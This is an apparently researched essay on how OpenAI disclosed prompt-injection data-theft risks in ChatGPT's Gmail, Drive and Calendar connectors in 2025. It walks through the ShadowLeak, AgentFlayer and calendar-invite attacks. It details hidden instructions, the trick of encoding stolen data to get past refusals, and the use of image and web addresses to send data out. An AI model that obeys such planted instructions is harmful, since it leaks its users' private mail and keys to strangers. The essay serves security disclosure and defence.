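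The surviving copy of the post is from September 2026. OpenAI has added a notice at the top calling the post outdated, which suggests that it did not change the text below. Enterprise AI World's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT agent Bringing Agentic Capabilities to the Masses*, in a copy from September 2025, quotes two sentences from the post's discussion of risk, and both match the surviving copy.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published the same day, gives a connector as an example of a place an attacker might steal data from. OpenAI wrote that injections could do more damage than in previous launches because the agent had access to more tools at once. The agent's safeguards included automated monitors, confirmation prompts before certain actions, and a "watch mode" that paused the agent if the user left while it was working somewhere sensitive, such as an email account. OpenAI also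 limited the agent's command line to downloading images and certain datasets.

At launch OpenAI also turned off memory for the agent, so that a prompt injection could not be used to steal what ChatGPT remembered about the user. Ordinary ChatGPT kept its memory, and by late June the connectors help article told users that ChatGPT might remember information it found through a connector, which it described as a convenience. The agent had more ways to send data out, which may justify the difference.

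The card also reports how often the model resisted attacks, so higher percentages are better. The Operator columns refer to versions of that tool built on two earlier models.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator, GPT-4o | Operator, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring planted instructions and theft attempts on web pages, text browser | 99.5% | Not given | Not given |
| Ignoring planted instructions, visual browser | 95% | 82% | 89% |
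| Resisting theft of data already in the conversation, visual browser | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Resisting theft of data that the agent would first have to fetch, visual browser | 67% | 58% | 75% |

The last test is closest to Maria's case, in which a stranger's email makes ChatGPT look for a bank statement. The agent failed a third of the time, and it did worse than the o3 version of Operator on both theft tests. These results are much worse than the near-perfect scores in February, when OpenAI had tested only attacks meant to change the answer.

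OpenAI tested the model alone, without the monitors, confirmations and other protections around it, and built the visual-browser tests from scenarios that its testers had found during attacks. The results therefore do not mean that a third of real attacks would have succeeded. OpenAI did not publish the number of cases. The agent encountered the attacks in a browser, so the results also do not show how it, or ordinary chat, would treat a hostile email that arrived through the Gmail connector.

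Confirmation prompts did better. The agent asked for confirmation before 91% of the actions that required it, a figure OpenAI considered an underestimate, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. The prompts would help if an attacker tried to have the data sent by email, but they would help less with a web request, which might not look like an action that needs approval.

Several cybersecurity organisations also tried to steal data from the agent before launch. OpenAI withheld the details of their attacks to avoid helping future attackers. That is a good reason to keep the methods private, but OpenAI still told the agent's users that the danger existed.

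### The agent's help article

OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* gives the company's plainest example involving Gmail. A user asks the agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner by checking their calendar and recent emails. While researching, the agent comes across a malicious comment telling it to get a password reset code from Gmail and send it to a hostile website. An attacker could use that code to take over another of the user's accounts. The page advises enabling only the apps the task needs, avoiding vague requests such as "Check my email and handle everything", and stopping the agent if anything looks suspicious. It also links to the system card.

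This copy is from September 2026, by which time OpenAI had withdrawn the agent, and its use of "apps" shows that somebody edited the text after December 2025. Part of the advice is older. For *Enterprise pros examine how ChatGPT's agent mode prompts can go awry*, published by IT Brew on 7 August, Hurley (2025) asked OpenAI how companies could prevent unexpected data exposures. The company declined an interview and referred him to its help page, which already recommended disabling connectors unrelated to the task. The page also warned against open-ended requests about email, in different words from the later copy. Hurley did not mention the restaurant example, which OpenAI may have added later.

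Five days after that article appeared, OpenAI announced automatic use, which let users of ordinary chat leave Gmail connected and have ChatGPT decide when to open it. OpenAI had advised agent users to switch off connectors that a task did not need, because an unneeded connector gives an attacker more to steal. That reason also applies to chat, which could search the web, although chat's inability to click through websites or fill in forms is an argument for treating the two differently.

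Administrators had more controls. According to the September 2026 copy, agent mode was off by default for Enterprise workspaces, and owners could restrict it by role and choose which apps it could use. OpenAI also told administrators that its compliance logs would record conversations with the agent but not its individual app requests. An administrator investigating a theft might therefore see that an employee had asked for a summary, but not which searches the agent had run in the mailbox.

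Hurley's article also shows that outsiders understood the problem by then. Bret Kinsella, who runs a generative AI platform at Telus Digital, told Hurley that a command hidden in a calendar entry could make the agent retrieve data. He recommended limiting the agent to read-only access to calendars. He also said he did not think he had met a chief information security officer with a clear plan for such problems.

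### Sam Altman's post

A post on X by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the agent's launch was the company's closest statement that summer to Maria's case. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman issues strong warning over new ChatGPT service* (Rosemurgey, 2025) quoted it at length. Altman called the agent experimental and wrote that he would not yet use it for high-stakes tasks or with much personal information. His example of a risky request was asking the agent to look at the emails that came in overnight and do whatever was needed, without asking questions. He wrote that a malicious email might then succeed in "tricking the model into leaking your data".

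OpenAI's launch post and system card had both used a web page as their example of where the malicious text might be, while Altman's example was the user's inbox. He also recommended giving agents only the access a task required. He was happy to let the agent see his calendar to arrange a dinner, but it did not need that access to buy him clothes.

Altman's warning reached people who don't read system cards. Rosemurgey covered it for LADbible, a popular entertainment and news site. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent* covered the email example for readers interested in AI, and heise online's *Sam Altman advises against using your own ChatGPT agent* covered it for a German technology audience. But all three articles were about the agent, so someone who had connected Gmail to deep research six weeks earlier could conclude that the danger came from a product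 they did not use. heise online's *ShadowLeak* later reported that OpenAI had received a report of a specific flaw involving Gmail on 18 June, which Altman had not mentioned.

### Custom connectors and developer mode

The warnings for developers started earlier, in the month the Google connectors launched. JikGuard's *ChatGPT now supports MCP for business data access, but safety risks remain* (18 June 2025) reported that OpenAI advised against connecting to third-party MCP servers unless the service's own provider hosted them, because other servers might contain prompt injections or hidden malicious instructions. OpenAI also told users to report anything suspicious and avoid exposing sensitive data.

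JikGuard is an obscure source that paraphrases OpenAI, but it is the best available evidence of what the company told developers that month. OpenAI has since rewritten the guide as *Building MCP servers for plugins and API integrations*. The new title uses a product name from 2026, so we can't use the current text to confirm what the original said. In August, Hurley quoted a separate caution that OpenAI did not verify custom connectors and meant them only for developers.

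If JikGuard was describing the guide that OpenAI linked from its release notes, a developer who followed the link in the 4 June entry on custom connectors would have found a warning about prompt injection. That day's entry on Gmail and Drive linked users to a page that probably had no such warning.

The developer guide's advice was about who ran the server, so even a Gmail user who read it might have felt reassured. OpenAI offers the Gmail connector and Google holds the mail, so by that standard the connector is as safe as a connector can be. In Maria's case, however, both companies behave properly and the attack comes from someone who emailed her.

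OpenAI's strongest wording came with developer mode, a beta feature that let Plus and Pro subscribers use custom connectors that could change data as well as read it. It launched around 10 September 2025, judging by the news stories listed beside an early copy of a discussion on the forum Hacker News. In launch documentation quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI adds powerful but dangerous support for MCP in ChatGPT dev mode*, OpenAI called the feature "powerful but dangerous" and warned of risks including prompt injections, model mistakes that could destroy data, and malicious MCP servers that tried to steal information. ChatGPT also asked for confirmation before each action that changed data, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has launched developer mode for ChatGPT*.

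By April 2026, OpenAI had replaced "connectors" with "apps" in *ChatGPT Developer mode* and extended the feature to Business, Enterprise and Education accounts. The warning was otherwise the same and still included the word "dangerous".

Developers took the risk seriously in a Hacker News thread, *ChatGPT Developer Mode*, which meetpateltech started and which collected more than 500 points. Simon Willison called the feature dangerous and wondered how many people would turn it on without understanding the risks. He added that it came with plenty of warnings, but "we all know how much attention people pay to those". Other commenters discussed whether a second model could filter out hostile text. One replied that the filter would need to be about as intelligent as the model it protected, and could then be fooled the same way. Another objected that filtering every response would slow everything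 down and block legitimate content.

One commenter in the thread complained that telling people they can "avoid" a problem lets them believe they can eliminate it, and another said the same of "mitigate". They were talking about false answers from chatbots, but the point applies to security documents too. OpenAI was careful to tell users in its agent help article that its safeguards did not eliminate all the risks.

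### Would someone connecting Gmail have seen any of this?

A user who took the obvious route to the Gmail connector in 2025, from the release notes to the connectors help article, probably would not have seen a warning about prompt injection or a link to a system card. The October 2026 copy of the release notes has no entry for ChatGPT agent or developer mode, so OpenAI either never announced them there or later removed the entries. A user who read every entry from that summer in that copy would not find either feature's warnings.

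People who used the agent had a much better chance of seeing a relevant warning. Its help article shows a picture of the connectors menu with Gmail and Google Calendar switched on, next to advice to take extra care. Plus, Pro and Team subscribers could use the agent from July, so some people who connected Gmail must have seen the advice. But they would have had to work out for themselves that it also applied to deep research and ordinary chat.

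OpenAI arguably disclosed the risk. Its documents were public and free to read, and reporters repeated the warnings. By the end of July 2025, the company or its chief executive had written that a prompt injection could steal data through a web request, that the data could come from a connector, and that the instructions could arrive by email. OpenAI had also published test results in which its model failed a third of the time, which a company trying to hide the problem would be unlikely to publish.

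The argument that OpenAI disclosed the risk only to other audiences is based on where each piece appeared. The web request was in a technical report that predated connectors. The stolen connector data and the malicious email were in warnings about the agent, whose higher risk OpenAI attributed to its ability to take actions and use many tools. Someone who only wanted a summary of their mail could reasonably infer from this that reading was safe. The word "dangerous" was in a guide for developers. No known OpenAI page from those months combined these pieces for the people most likely to need them, subscribers about to let deep research read a mailbox containing messages from strangers.

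Both accounts are accurate. The first is a good answer to the charge that OpenAI kept the danger secret. The second matters more to whether Gmail users could make an informed choice, because users can only weigh a risk they know applies to them. Willison's remark about unread warnings suggests a limit to what a better-placed warning would have achieved, though he was writing about people who had deliberately switched on a developer feature. Gmail users had less reason to suspect a danger, so a sentence on the connection page might have told them something new.

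The deep research system card stated that deep research could not open arbitrary web addresses. A careful user who read this before connecting Gmail might well have concluded that their mail was safe. In June 2025, researchers at the security company Radware were investigating whether that was true.

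## June to September 2025: ShadowLeak and Gmail in deep research

On 18 June 2025, two weeks after OpenAI connected Gmail to deep research, Radware told the company that a single email could make ChatGPT send private data from a user's mailbox to a stranger. Gabi Nakibly and Zvika Babo led Radware's research, with help from Maor Uziel. They called the flaw ShadowLeak.

### What the email did

The test in Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) closely resembles Maria's case. The victim has connected Gmail and lets deep research use the mailbox and the web in the same session. The mailbox contains a genuine message from the personnel department with an employee's full name and home address. The attacker sends an email about a restructuring package that reads like a colleague's follow-up with a few action items. The email also contains instructions for the assistant to find the employee's details and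 look them up at a web address the attacker controls. An attacker can hide these instructions in white text on a white background, although the wording Radware published reads almost like office procedure.

Later, the victim asks deep research to go through the day's emails and check every source that might have information about the process for new employees. Deep research reads both messages, adds the employee's name and address to the end of the attacker's web address and opens it, which sends the details to the attacker's server. Deep research does not ask the victim to approve anything.

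The victim's request and the bait both concerned personnel matters. According to Radware's threat advisory, even a request to summarize the day's emails triggers the attack. But OpenAI later linked a success rate only to the request about new employees, so nobody outside the two companies knows how often Maria's request for a summary would have triggered it.

### Which safeguards held

The agent refused the instructions in Radware's first emails. One email told it outright to send personal data to an outside address, and another presented the transfer as the user's own request. Several rewordings also failed. When the agent came across the attacker's address, it flagged the address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it.

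The researchers then asked the agent which tools it had and learned that it could open a web page directly. ChatGPT also displayed parts of the model's reasoning, which helped them see why each attempt failed. When their emails named the tool, the agent tried it, but the requests often failed, probably because of further restrictions on suspicious addresses. The researchers next told the agent that the connection was causing the failures and that it should keep trying. Some requests then got through, though not always with the stolen data attached.

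The agent still would not put readable personal details into a web address. The researchers got past this by telling the model to encode the details first, supposedly to protect them, although anyone can reverse that encoding.

Radware's explanation is that the model encoded the data itself, so the part of the system that made the web request saw only a harmless string. This is plausible, but Radware was testing from outside and had to guess how the system was layered by seeing which requests succeeded. The model itself may have refused to send readable data, then sent it in encoded form once the email said this made it secure. In either case, the safeguard depended on recognising private information, and the attacker could change how that information looked.

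A June 2026 copy of OpenAI's help page on deep research states that the mode uses only read actions from connected apps. That limit would not have stopped ShadowLeak, which needed only to read the mailbox and open a web page.

### How often the attack worked

Radware reported a 100% success rate "in repeated tests" for the final version but did not publish the number of trials. Ten successes in ten attempts would be compatible with a true rate as low as 74%, and a hundred in a hundred with one as low as about 97%. Radware also reported in its advisory that a simple instruction with a plain web address worked roughly half the time. The rate rose considerably when the researchers added urgency and made the address look like a compliance check in an employee directory.

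In its post on designing agents, OpenAI reported a lower success rate, with the email working in half of its test runs. That email is the sample from Radware's appendix, cut off before the web address, and the user's request is also the same, although OpenAI does not name Radware. OpenAI did not give the number of runs, the date or the version of deep research.

The email OpenAI reproduced is the refined kind, which according to Radware should have worked more than half the time. The two companies may have tested different versions of the model. Radware also described its published email as one of several that worked, so the 100% figure may refer to a different email. OpenAI's figure is safer to use, because the company had no reason to exaggerate a flaw in its own product.

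Even a 50% success rate is bad for an attack that takes only one email, since the attacker can write to many people or try the same person again. It is also about 500 times the success rate of text attacks in OpenAI's February tests of the finished safeguards. Radware's researchers had kept adapting their email to the agent's refusals until one version worked.

### What happened to the URL restriction?

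According to the system card, deep research could not construct arbitrary URLs, but in Radware's test it put a person's home address into a URL. OpenAI has not publicly explained the contradiction.

OpenAI may have loosened the rule between February and June, although no known OpenAI document mentions such a change. Radware found that the agent's browsing tool had no restriction comparable to the check OpenAI applied to image addresses in ChatGPT's answers. This is equally consistent with OpenAI having dropped the rule and with the rule never having covered this tool.

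Another possibility is that the restriction did not account for connectors. OpenAI may have let the agent open any address that appeared in material it had read, including emails as well as web pages. This would explain why the agent could open the attacker's site, but not why it could add data to the address.

The restriction might also have been in force and failed. Radware met some resistance, but the researchers called the restrictions "soft" and "non-deterministic". A firm ban on constructed addresses would have stopped every attempt, including the encoded ones. The restrictions behaved more like a judgement about how suspicious each request looked, which an attacker can defeat by trying again or changing the wording.

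OpenAI had already applied a similar safeguard unevenly. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger recalls telling the company in early 2023 that data could be stolen through web addresses. OpenAI added a check called url_safe that December but left it out of some places, including its macOS and iOS apps, and extended its protections around August 2025. Rehberger warns that a good safeguard does little if other developers at the company don't know about it or don't adopt it.

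The most likely explanation is that the protection promised in the February system card did not fully cover deep research's browsing in June. The main evidence is how OpenAI repaired the flaw. In *ZombieAgent*, a post about later attacks, Radware wrote that OpenAI had barred ChatGPT from modifying URLs. ChatGPT would open an address exactly as provided but refuse to add anything to it, even when explicitly told to. This is close to what the system card had promised, so OpenAI would have had little left to prohibit if that promise had fully covered deep research.

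Radware described the repair from outside and did not date it, so the match is only suggestive. It is unclear whether the card's claim was accurate when OpenAI wrote it, but by June it overstated the protection Gmail users had. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that the link check it now calls Safe Url also covered searches and page visits in deep research.

### Why a company's own monitoring would miss it

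Earlier attacks on AI assistants usually sent data out through the victim's browser or app, which security researchers call a client-side leak. The model would write an answer containing an image, with private data in the image's address, and the victim's browser would send the data to the attacker when it loaded the image. AgentFlayer worked this way, as did EchoLeak, which the company Aim Security disclosed.

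A client-side request crosses a network the company controls, so the company has a chance to notice or block it, though the chance may be slim. In EchoLeak, the request went to a Microsoft Teams address, which the organisation trusted, and Teams then forwarded the data to the attacker.

ShadowLeak was a server-side leak, which Radware calls "service-side". Deep research runs on OpenAI's servers, which fetched the mail directly from Google and opened the attacker's page. The company's web filter or monitoring software could have detected only an employee's laptop sending a question to ChatGPT and receiving a report, so blocking the attacker's site on the office network would have made no difference.

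Radware wrote in its advisory that the attack leaves no forensic evidence "at the organization's boundary". Evidence could still exist elsewhere, since the malicious email stays in the mailbox until somebody deletes it, and OpenAI could have recorded which pages its own systems opened. But a company would have to know which email to look for, and would need OpenAI's help to find out whether the attack had succeeded.

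The victim might also have seen signs of the attack. Radware wrote that the interface displayed nothing, but Rehberger, who studied deep research at about the same time, found that its activity pane listed the agent's steps and the data it sent to connected tools. Neither account establishes whether a ShadowLeak request would have appeared there. Few people would read such a list after a run that can last half an hour, and by then the data would already have been leaked.

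Radware recommended removing hidden text from emails before an assistant reads them, but conceded that this does little against an attack that manipulates the agent itself. It preferred monitoring the agent's actions and comparing them with the user's request. Such a monitor might well have caught the agent opening an unknown website with an employee's home address in the link, since that has little to do with reading about a hiring process. For deep research, however, OpenAI would have to run the monitor or give customers a live record of the agent's actions.

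### From report to publication

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June | OpenAI announces the Gmail connector for deep research |
| 18 June | Radware reports ShadowLeak through Bugcrowd, a platform for reporting security flaws |
| 19 June | Bugcrowd passes the report to OpenAI, and Radware adds a more reliable version of the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI launches ChatGPT agent, with a warning that prompt injection could expose data from a connector |
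| Early August | OpenAI fixes the flaw without telling Radware |
| 12 August | OpenAI announces automatic use of Gmail, Calendar and Contacts in ordinary chat |
| 3 September | OpenAI acknowledges the flaw and marks it as resolved |
| 18 September | Radware publishes its findings |

Radware is the source for the date of the fix, but it gave no exact day and did not explain how it knew. Its researchers probably noticed that their attack emails had stopped working. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft* described the fix as silent. In its press release, Radware praised OpenAI's collaboration and said that OpenAI gave notice of the fix on 3 September. Based on Radware's date for the fix, the flaw was open for about two months after launch, including more than six weeks after OpenAI received the report.

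If "early August" means before the 12th, OpenAI had fixed this vulnerability before it announced automatic use. The sequence does not show whether one event influenced the other. Radware demonstrated the attack in deep research and published no test of the same email in ordinary chat.

OpenAI could have warned Gmail users of the general danger, as it warned users of the agent on 17 July, while keeping the attack private until it had fixed the flaw. A sentence saying that a stranger's email might contain instructions for ChatGPT would have revealed nothing about Radware's method.

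OpenAI's release notes for August and September, as they appeared in October 2026, do not mention the flaw or the fix. They do record minor changes, such as an update on 8 August, around the time of the repair, that made image generation slightly more efficient for free users. Online services often fix security flaws without announcing them, and ChatGPT's users had nothing to install. But people who had connected Gmail in June could not learn from the notes that their mail had been at risk.

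### Data that moves between tools without an attacker

Connected data can also leave a session through the product's normal operation. Rehberger examined this in Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*. The article was number 24 of 29 in his August 2025 series on flaws in AI products, according to the series' *Wrap Up*, and he did the research about two months earlier.

Rehberger built a custom connector that logged everything ChatGPT sent to it. OpenAI accepted custom connectors only if they offered exactly two functions, "search" and "fetch", and it rejected one of his earlier attempts for breaking this rule. He considered the rule a sensible precaution because it kept tools that change or delete data away from the agent. But if deep research reads a user's email and then searches another service, it may send words from the email in the query.

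OpenAI had disclosed this for web searches. The statement appears in the December 2025 copy of the connectors article, but Rehberger quoted it in August, so it was already public then. He found that those searches went to Microsoft's Bing and to the shopping platform Shopify.

Rehberger then tried to force a leak. He connected his logging server and Linear, a software issue tracker, and asked deep research for a table of all open issues. He had planted instructions in some Linear tickets and in his server's tool description. ChatGPT sent his server sensitive information from the tickets, combining a service's name and its login credentials from different tickets into one query. It also began writing its queries like a caveman, as the tool description had instructed.

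In the same run, deep research came across an old ticket that Rehberger had left in Linear from an experiment with a different AI product. He had not meant the ticket for ChatGPT, but its instructions led deep research to look for a way to post a message on Slack, the workplace chat service.

Ordinary data flows and forced leaks call for different disclosures. A user who read OpenAI's sentence about web searches could decide whether to accept that practice. In a forced leak, hostile text determines what ChatGPT sends, and the recipient can be the attacker. The OpenAI statements that Rehberger quoted cover only the ordinary flow and would give a reader little reason to suspect the attack.

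The attack in his experiment was also easier to avoid than ShadowLeak, because the user would have to add an untrustworthy connector, which OpenAI was already advising developers against. The victim in Radware's ShadowLeak attack used only Gmail and OpenAI's own web browsing, so advice about choosing connectors would not have helped.

More broadly, Rehberger recommended keeping sensitive sources out of sessions that include untrusted ones, and considering the search companies before turning on web search. For Gmail, that would mean researching a mailbox without the web. Radware's setup had both Gmail and the web switched on, and it published no test with the web off, so it is unproven that this would have stopped ShadowLeak. It would have removed the most obvious route for sending data out.

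### How far to trust the finding

Radware has a commercial interest in ShadowLeak. It used the publication to invite readers to a webinar and a private trial of a product for protecting AI agents, and its press release cited the number of ChatGPT's business users as a sign of the potential exposure. Its advisory called the vulnerability "impossible to prevent", even though OpenAI had already fixed it.

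OpenAI's response makes the central finding hard to doubt. The company marked the flaw as resolved, and a spokesperson confirmed to The Record (*OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*) that it had received the report through its bug bounty programme. OpenAI later published its own success rate for the attack. Radware is the only source for the 100% figure and for the claim that the same method would work through Google Drive, Google Calendar or any other connector. That claim is reasonable, because deep research reads text from all of them, but Radware demonstrated the attack only with Gmail.

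No real theft through ShadowLeak is publicly known. A Radware spokesperson told The Record that the company had not seen anyone exploit the flaw. However, Radware also argues that the attack leaves nothing for outsiders to see, so this is weak evidence that no one did. OpenAI was in a much better position to check, because the requests came from its servers. In its statement to The Record, OpenAI welcomed the research and promised continued improvement, but did not address whether anyone had used the flaw.

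The OECD nevertheless lists the case as an "incident" in its AI monitor. The AI-written explanation in the OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* acknowledges that nobody has confirmed any exploitation and bases the label on the harm that could have followed. A count of incidents in that database would therefore include a laboratory demonstration on an invented employee.

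## August and September 2025: the poisoned document and the calendar invite

Radware kept ShadowLeak secret until 18 September 2025, so a different attack on ChatGPT's connectors became public first. On 6 August, at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas, Michael Bargury and Tamir Ishay Sharbat of the security company Zenity showed how hidden text in a document could make ChatGPT search a user's Google Drive and send the results to an attacker. They used the name AgentFlayer for this and for similar attacks on assistants from Microsoft, Google and Salesforce. Five weeks later Eito Miyamura, founder of the security firm EdisonWatch, posted a video in which a calendar invitation made ChatGPT leak a user's email. The two attacks used different kinds of connector and required different things from the victim, though press reports often treated them as the same problem.

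### A summary that turned into a search

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes the attack step by step. The victim has connected Google Drive and keeps a file of API keys there. The attacker writes an ordinary-looking document and adds instructions in tiny white type, which a person cannot see but ChatGPT can read. When the victim uploads the document and asks for a summary, the hidden instructions direct ChatGPT to search Drive for the keys instead and put them into the web address of an image. They also include an invented reason why the keys are needed urgently. The keys reach the attacker as soon as ChatGPT's answer appears on the victim's screen.

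Suppose a stranger sends Maria a business proposal and she asks ChatGPT to summarise it. She has no reason to expect ChatGPT to open any other file. TechSpot reported that each request could carry only a limited amount of data, but that limit offers little protection, because an API key is short and can give access to a whole account.

How the document reached ChatGPT is less clear. In Zenity Labs' account, the victim uploads it. Zenity (2025) instead described an "email-triggered" attack in a press release. Bargury wrote in *Pwn the Enterprise* (2025), on his blog mbgsec, that an attacker needed only the victim's email address. TechSpot reported that the attacker could share the file through Google Drive and would receive the keys the next time the victim used ChatGPT. A reporter who attended the talk also wrote, in SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers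 say* (2025), that the instructions came from Google Drive.

These versions are compatible, since anyone who knows an email address can share a Drive file with it. But ChatGPT would have to retrieve the shared file while answering a question, so TechSpot's "next time" is probably too strong. Zenity published every step only for the upload version. That version is also easier to avoid, because Maria can refuse to upload a stranger's file but cannot easily stop a stranger from sharing one with her.

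Zenity Labs does not mention the victim selecting Drive for that conversation, although in June Pro subscribers had to choose it from a menu. The victim may have done so off camera, or Drive may have been a synced connector. In the December 2025 copy of its connectors article, OpenAI said that ChatGPT consulted synced content whenever it judged this helpful, without users selecting a source. If that was already true in August, people who had synced Drive had given ChatGPT standing access to it, even though automatic use covered only Gmail, Calendar and Contacts.

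Bargury also claimed that the attack could plant false memories in ChatGPT and so control later conversations. In one of his videos, a planted memory made ChatGPT recommend a malicious code library to someone who asked for programming help. The false memory could remain even after the victim deleted the document.

### Images as an outbound route

ChatGPT formats its answers in Markdown, a simple notation that represents an image as a web address with some punctuation around it. When an answer contains an image, the user's browser immediately requests it from that address, and the request includes any private data in the address.

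This trick was more than two years old when Zenity used it. In *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (2023), Willison credited it to Roman Samoilenko, who used an image one pixel wide. In May 2023, two years before OpenAI offered its own Gmail connector, Rehberger showed a web page making ChatGPT fetch a user's latest Gmail messages and send them out through a web address, as Willison recounted in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*. The demonstration used two ChatGPT plugins, which were then third-party add-ons and are different from the plugins OpenAI introduced in July 2026.

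Under the url_safe check of December 2023, ChatGPT's web app sent each image's address to OpenAI's servers, which classified it as safe or unsafe, before displaying the image. Rehberger described his first tests of the check in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. He prepared 36 image addresses, one for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT loaded nine of them, enough to send the word "hi" one letter per request. An attacker using this method would get very little data and leave a trail in OpenAI's records, so Rehberger considered the check an improvement.

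He also noted that OpenAI had not explained how it decided which addresses were safe. In *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* (2023), Willison called the solution "half-baked" and pointed out that OpenAI had not simply blocked images from other sites.

In 2024 a researcher at the security company Imperva worked out ChatGPT's main rule for loading images by testing it. According to Imperva's *From ChatBot To SpyBot*, ChatGPT would load an image only if its address had already appeared in the conversation. The rule is sensible because an address that existed before the model searched the victim's files cannot contain what the search found. Bargury described the check similarly in July 2025.

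The check stopped Zenity's first attempt, which used an unfamiliar server, but not the second, because the check also trusted some whole domains. Willison explains in *The Summer of Johann* (2025) that this is weak protection when outsiders can rent space on a trusted domain and log the requests sent there.

OpenAI already knew about this weakness. On 1 August, five days before Zenity's talk, Rehberger published Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, in which he used it to steal a user's chat history. He wrote that he had reported it and several others to OpenAI in October 2024, and that some of them were still open. He had asked OpenAI for an update several times over the previous month without getting one, though he noticed that the check no longer ran visibly in the browser, a sign that OpenAI was working on it. He also asked the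 company to publish the list of trusted domains and let enterprise customers manage it.

If Rehberger's dates are right, OpenAI had known about the gap for about eight months when it connected ChatGPT to Gmail and Drive in June 2025. When he reported it, the private data at risk was mostly what a user had typed, uploaded or let ChatGPT remember. The connectors added the contents of those accounts. OpenAI could hardly have described an unfixed gap in its launch notes, but it could have fixed it first or warned in general terms that a document might cause ChatGPT to send data out.

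### The repair and the press statements

According to TechSpot, the researchers told OpenAI about AgentFlayer earlier in 2025, and the company introduced measures to block it. Neither TechSpot nor Zenity gave the exact date of the report or the fix. Bargury wrote that OpenAI paid a $1,111 bounty, while Microsoft paid $8,000 for the flaw his team found in Copilot Studio, its tool for building AI agents.

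Bargury listed the ChatGPT flaw as "fixed (injection we used no longer works)", which could mean either that OpenAI had closed the route through which the keys left or that it had only made ChatGPT refuse that particular text. At Black Hat, Bargury dismissed a similar fix by Microsoft because an attacker can reword the instructions. Zenity Labs concluded that OpenAI's protections were still not enough.

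Bargury had published a post about this distinction on mbgsec on 19 July. He calls a safeguard "soft" if it depends on a model's judgement, as safety training and injection filters do, and "hard" if ordinary software enforces it. Someone can always find wording that defeats a soft safeguard, while a hard one fails only because of a bug, which its maker can fix. Bargury counted url_safe as a hard safeguard, "Until someone finds a bypass."

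AgentFlayer had to defeat both kinds of defense. The hidden text persuaded the model to look for the keys, and the trusted domain got them past the link check. By Bargury's reasoning, fixing the link check is worth more because it also protects against injections that nobody has written yet. Rehberger dated an extension of OpenAI's link protections to around August 2025, so the company may have made that fix around then. But *HackedGPT*, from Tenable, another security company, later reported a further way around the features that protect ChatGPT users from such attacks.

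According to TechSpot, Andy Wen, senior director of security for Google Workspace, said that the weakness was not specific to Google's platform and that Google was working on stronger protections against hidden prompts for its own AI services. He was right about the platform, since Drive had only given a file to an application that the user had authorised. But protections inside Google's AI would not protect someone using ChatGPT. TechSpot reported that OpenAI had acted, but it printed no statement from the company and did not say what OpenAI advised people with Drive connected to do.

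Zenity had a commercial interest in making the attack sound as serious as possible. The press release promotes the company's security platform and invites conference visitors to its booth, and in 2026 an investor still cited AgentFlayer in Intel Capital's *Zenity Raises $125 Million*. Some of Zenity's claims go too far. Bargury wrote that a layperson had no way to protect themselves, but a person who knew about the danger could have disconnected Drive or declined to upload the file. The basic finding is still well supported, because OpenAI paid for the report and Rehberger, who was not selling a product, had independently described the same gap in the link check.

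Zenity did not publish how often the attack worked, and it may not have worked reliably. In a test in Bargury's July post, GPT-4o refused to save a malicious memory he had planted through a Drive document.

### What Maria would have needed to know

Before uploading the proposal, Maria would have needed to know that a document can contain instructions she can't see, that ChatGPT might follow them and access other files in her Drive, and that displaying a picture can send data to a stranger. Few people without technical training would guess that last fact.

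OpenAI mentioned none of this in its June release notes, and probably not in the connectors help article either. The closest warning was in the July launch post for ChatGPT agent, but it was about instructions on web pages and a product Maria was not using. Even a more technical user could not have checked the trusted domains, because Rehberger was still asking OpenAI to publish them.

### Miyamura's calendar invitation

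SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT's Calendar Integration Can Be Exploited to Steal Emails* gives the best account of Miyamura's demonstration. An attacker who knows the victim's email address sends a calendar invitation that contains instructions for ChatGPT. The victim does not have to accept the invitation. When the victim later asks ChatGPT to check the calendar and help prepare for the day, ChatGPT reads the invitation, searches the victim's inbox for sensitive information and emails what it finds to an address the attacker chose.

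In August the security company SafeBreach had already used an invitation to make Google's Gemini delete calendar events, reveal the victim's location, control home appliances and leak emails. Miyamura acknowledged that the weakness was not unique to OpenAI. SecurityWeek reported that nobody had told OpenAI about his findings, because they belonged to a known class of problem. OpenAI therefore provided no bounty, repair date or acknowledgement that would support his demonstration.

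### Whose connectors, and whose approval?

Reports differed on which connectors the demonstration used. 3DTested's *Compromised Google Calendar invites can hijack ChatGPT's Gmail connector and leak emails* (2025) focuses on OpenAI's own Gmail and Calendar connectors and ChatGPT's automatic use of them, so a reader who had connected Gmail in August would conclude that the attack applied to them. SecurityWeek reported instead that Miyamura had used the new support for MCP tools, which was available only in developer mode.

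SecurityWeek was right about the most important point. Miyamura's post, which 3DTested reproduced in part, begins with OpenAI's release of full MCP support on Wednesday, 10 September. VPNHub's *Google Calendar invites can trigger ChatGPT data leaks* quotes his caveat that OpenAI had made these tools available only in developer mode.

OpenAI's documentation supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Developer mode, apps and full MCP connectors in ChatGPT [beta]*, preserved on a mirror site as it stood on 7 December 2025, described OpenAI's own connectors as "search-only today" and told customers to use custom connectors for anything that changes data. If OpenAI's Gmail connector could not send mail in December, it almost certainly could not in September, when OpenAI's release notes also described only reading, so a custom tool must have sent the stolen emails.

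It is still unclear whether the connectors that read the calendar and the inbox were also custom tools or OpenAI's own, since by December users could combine both kinds in one request.

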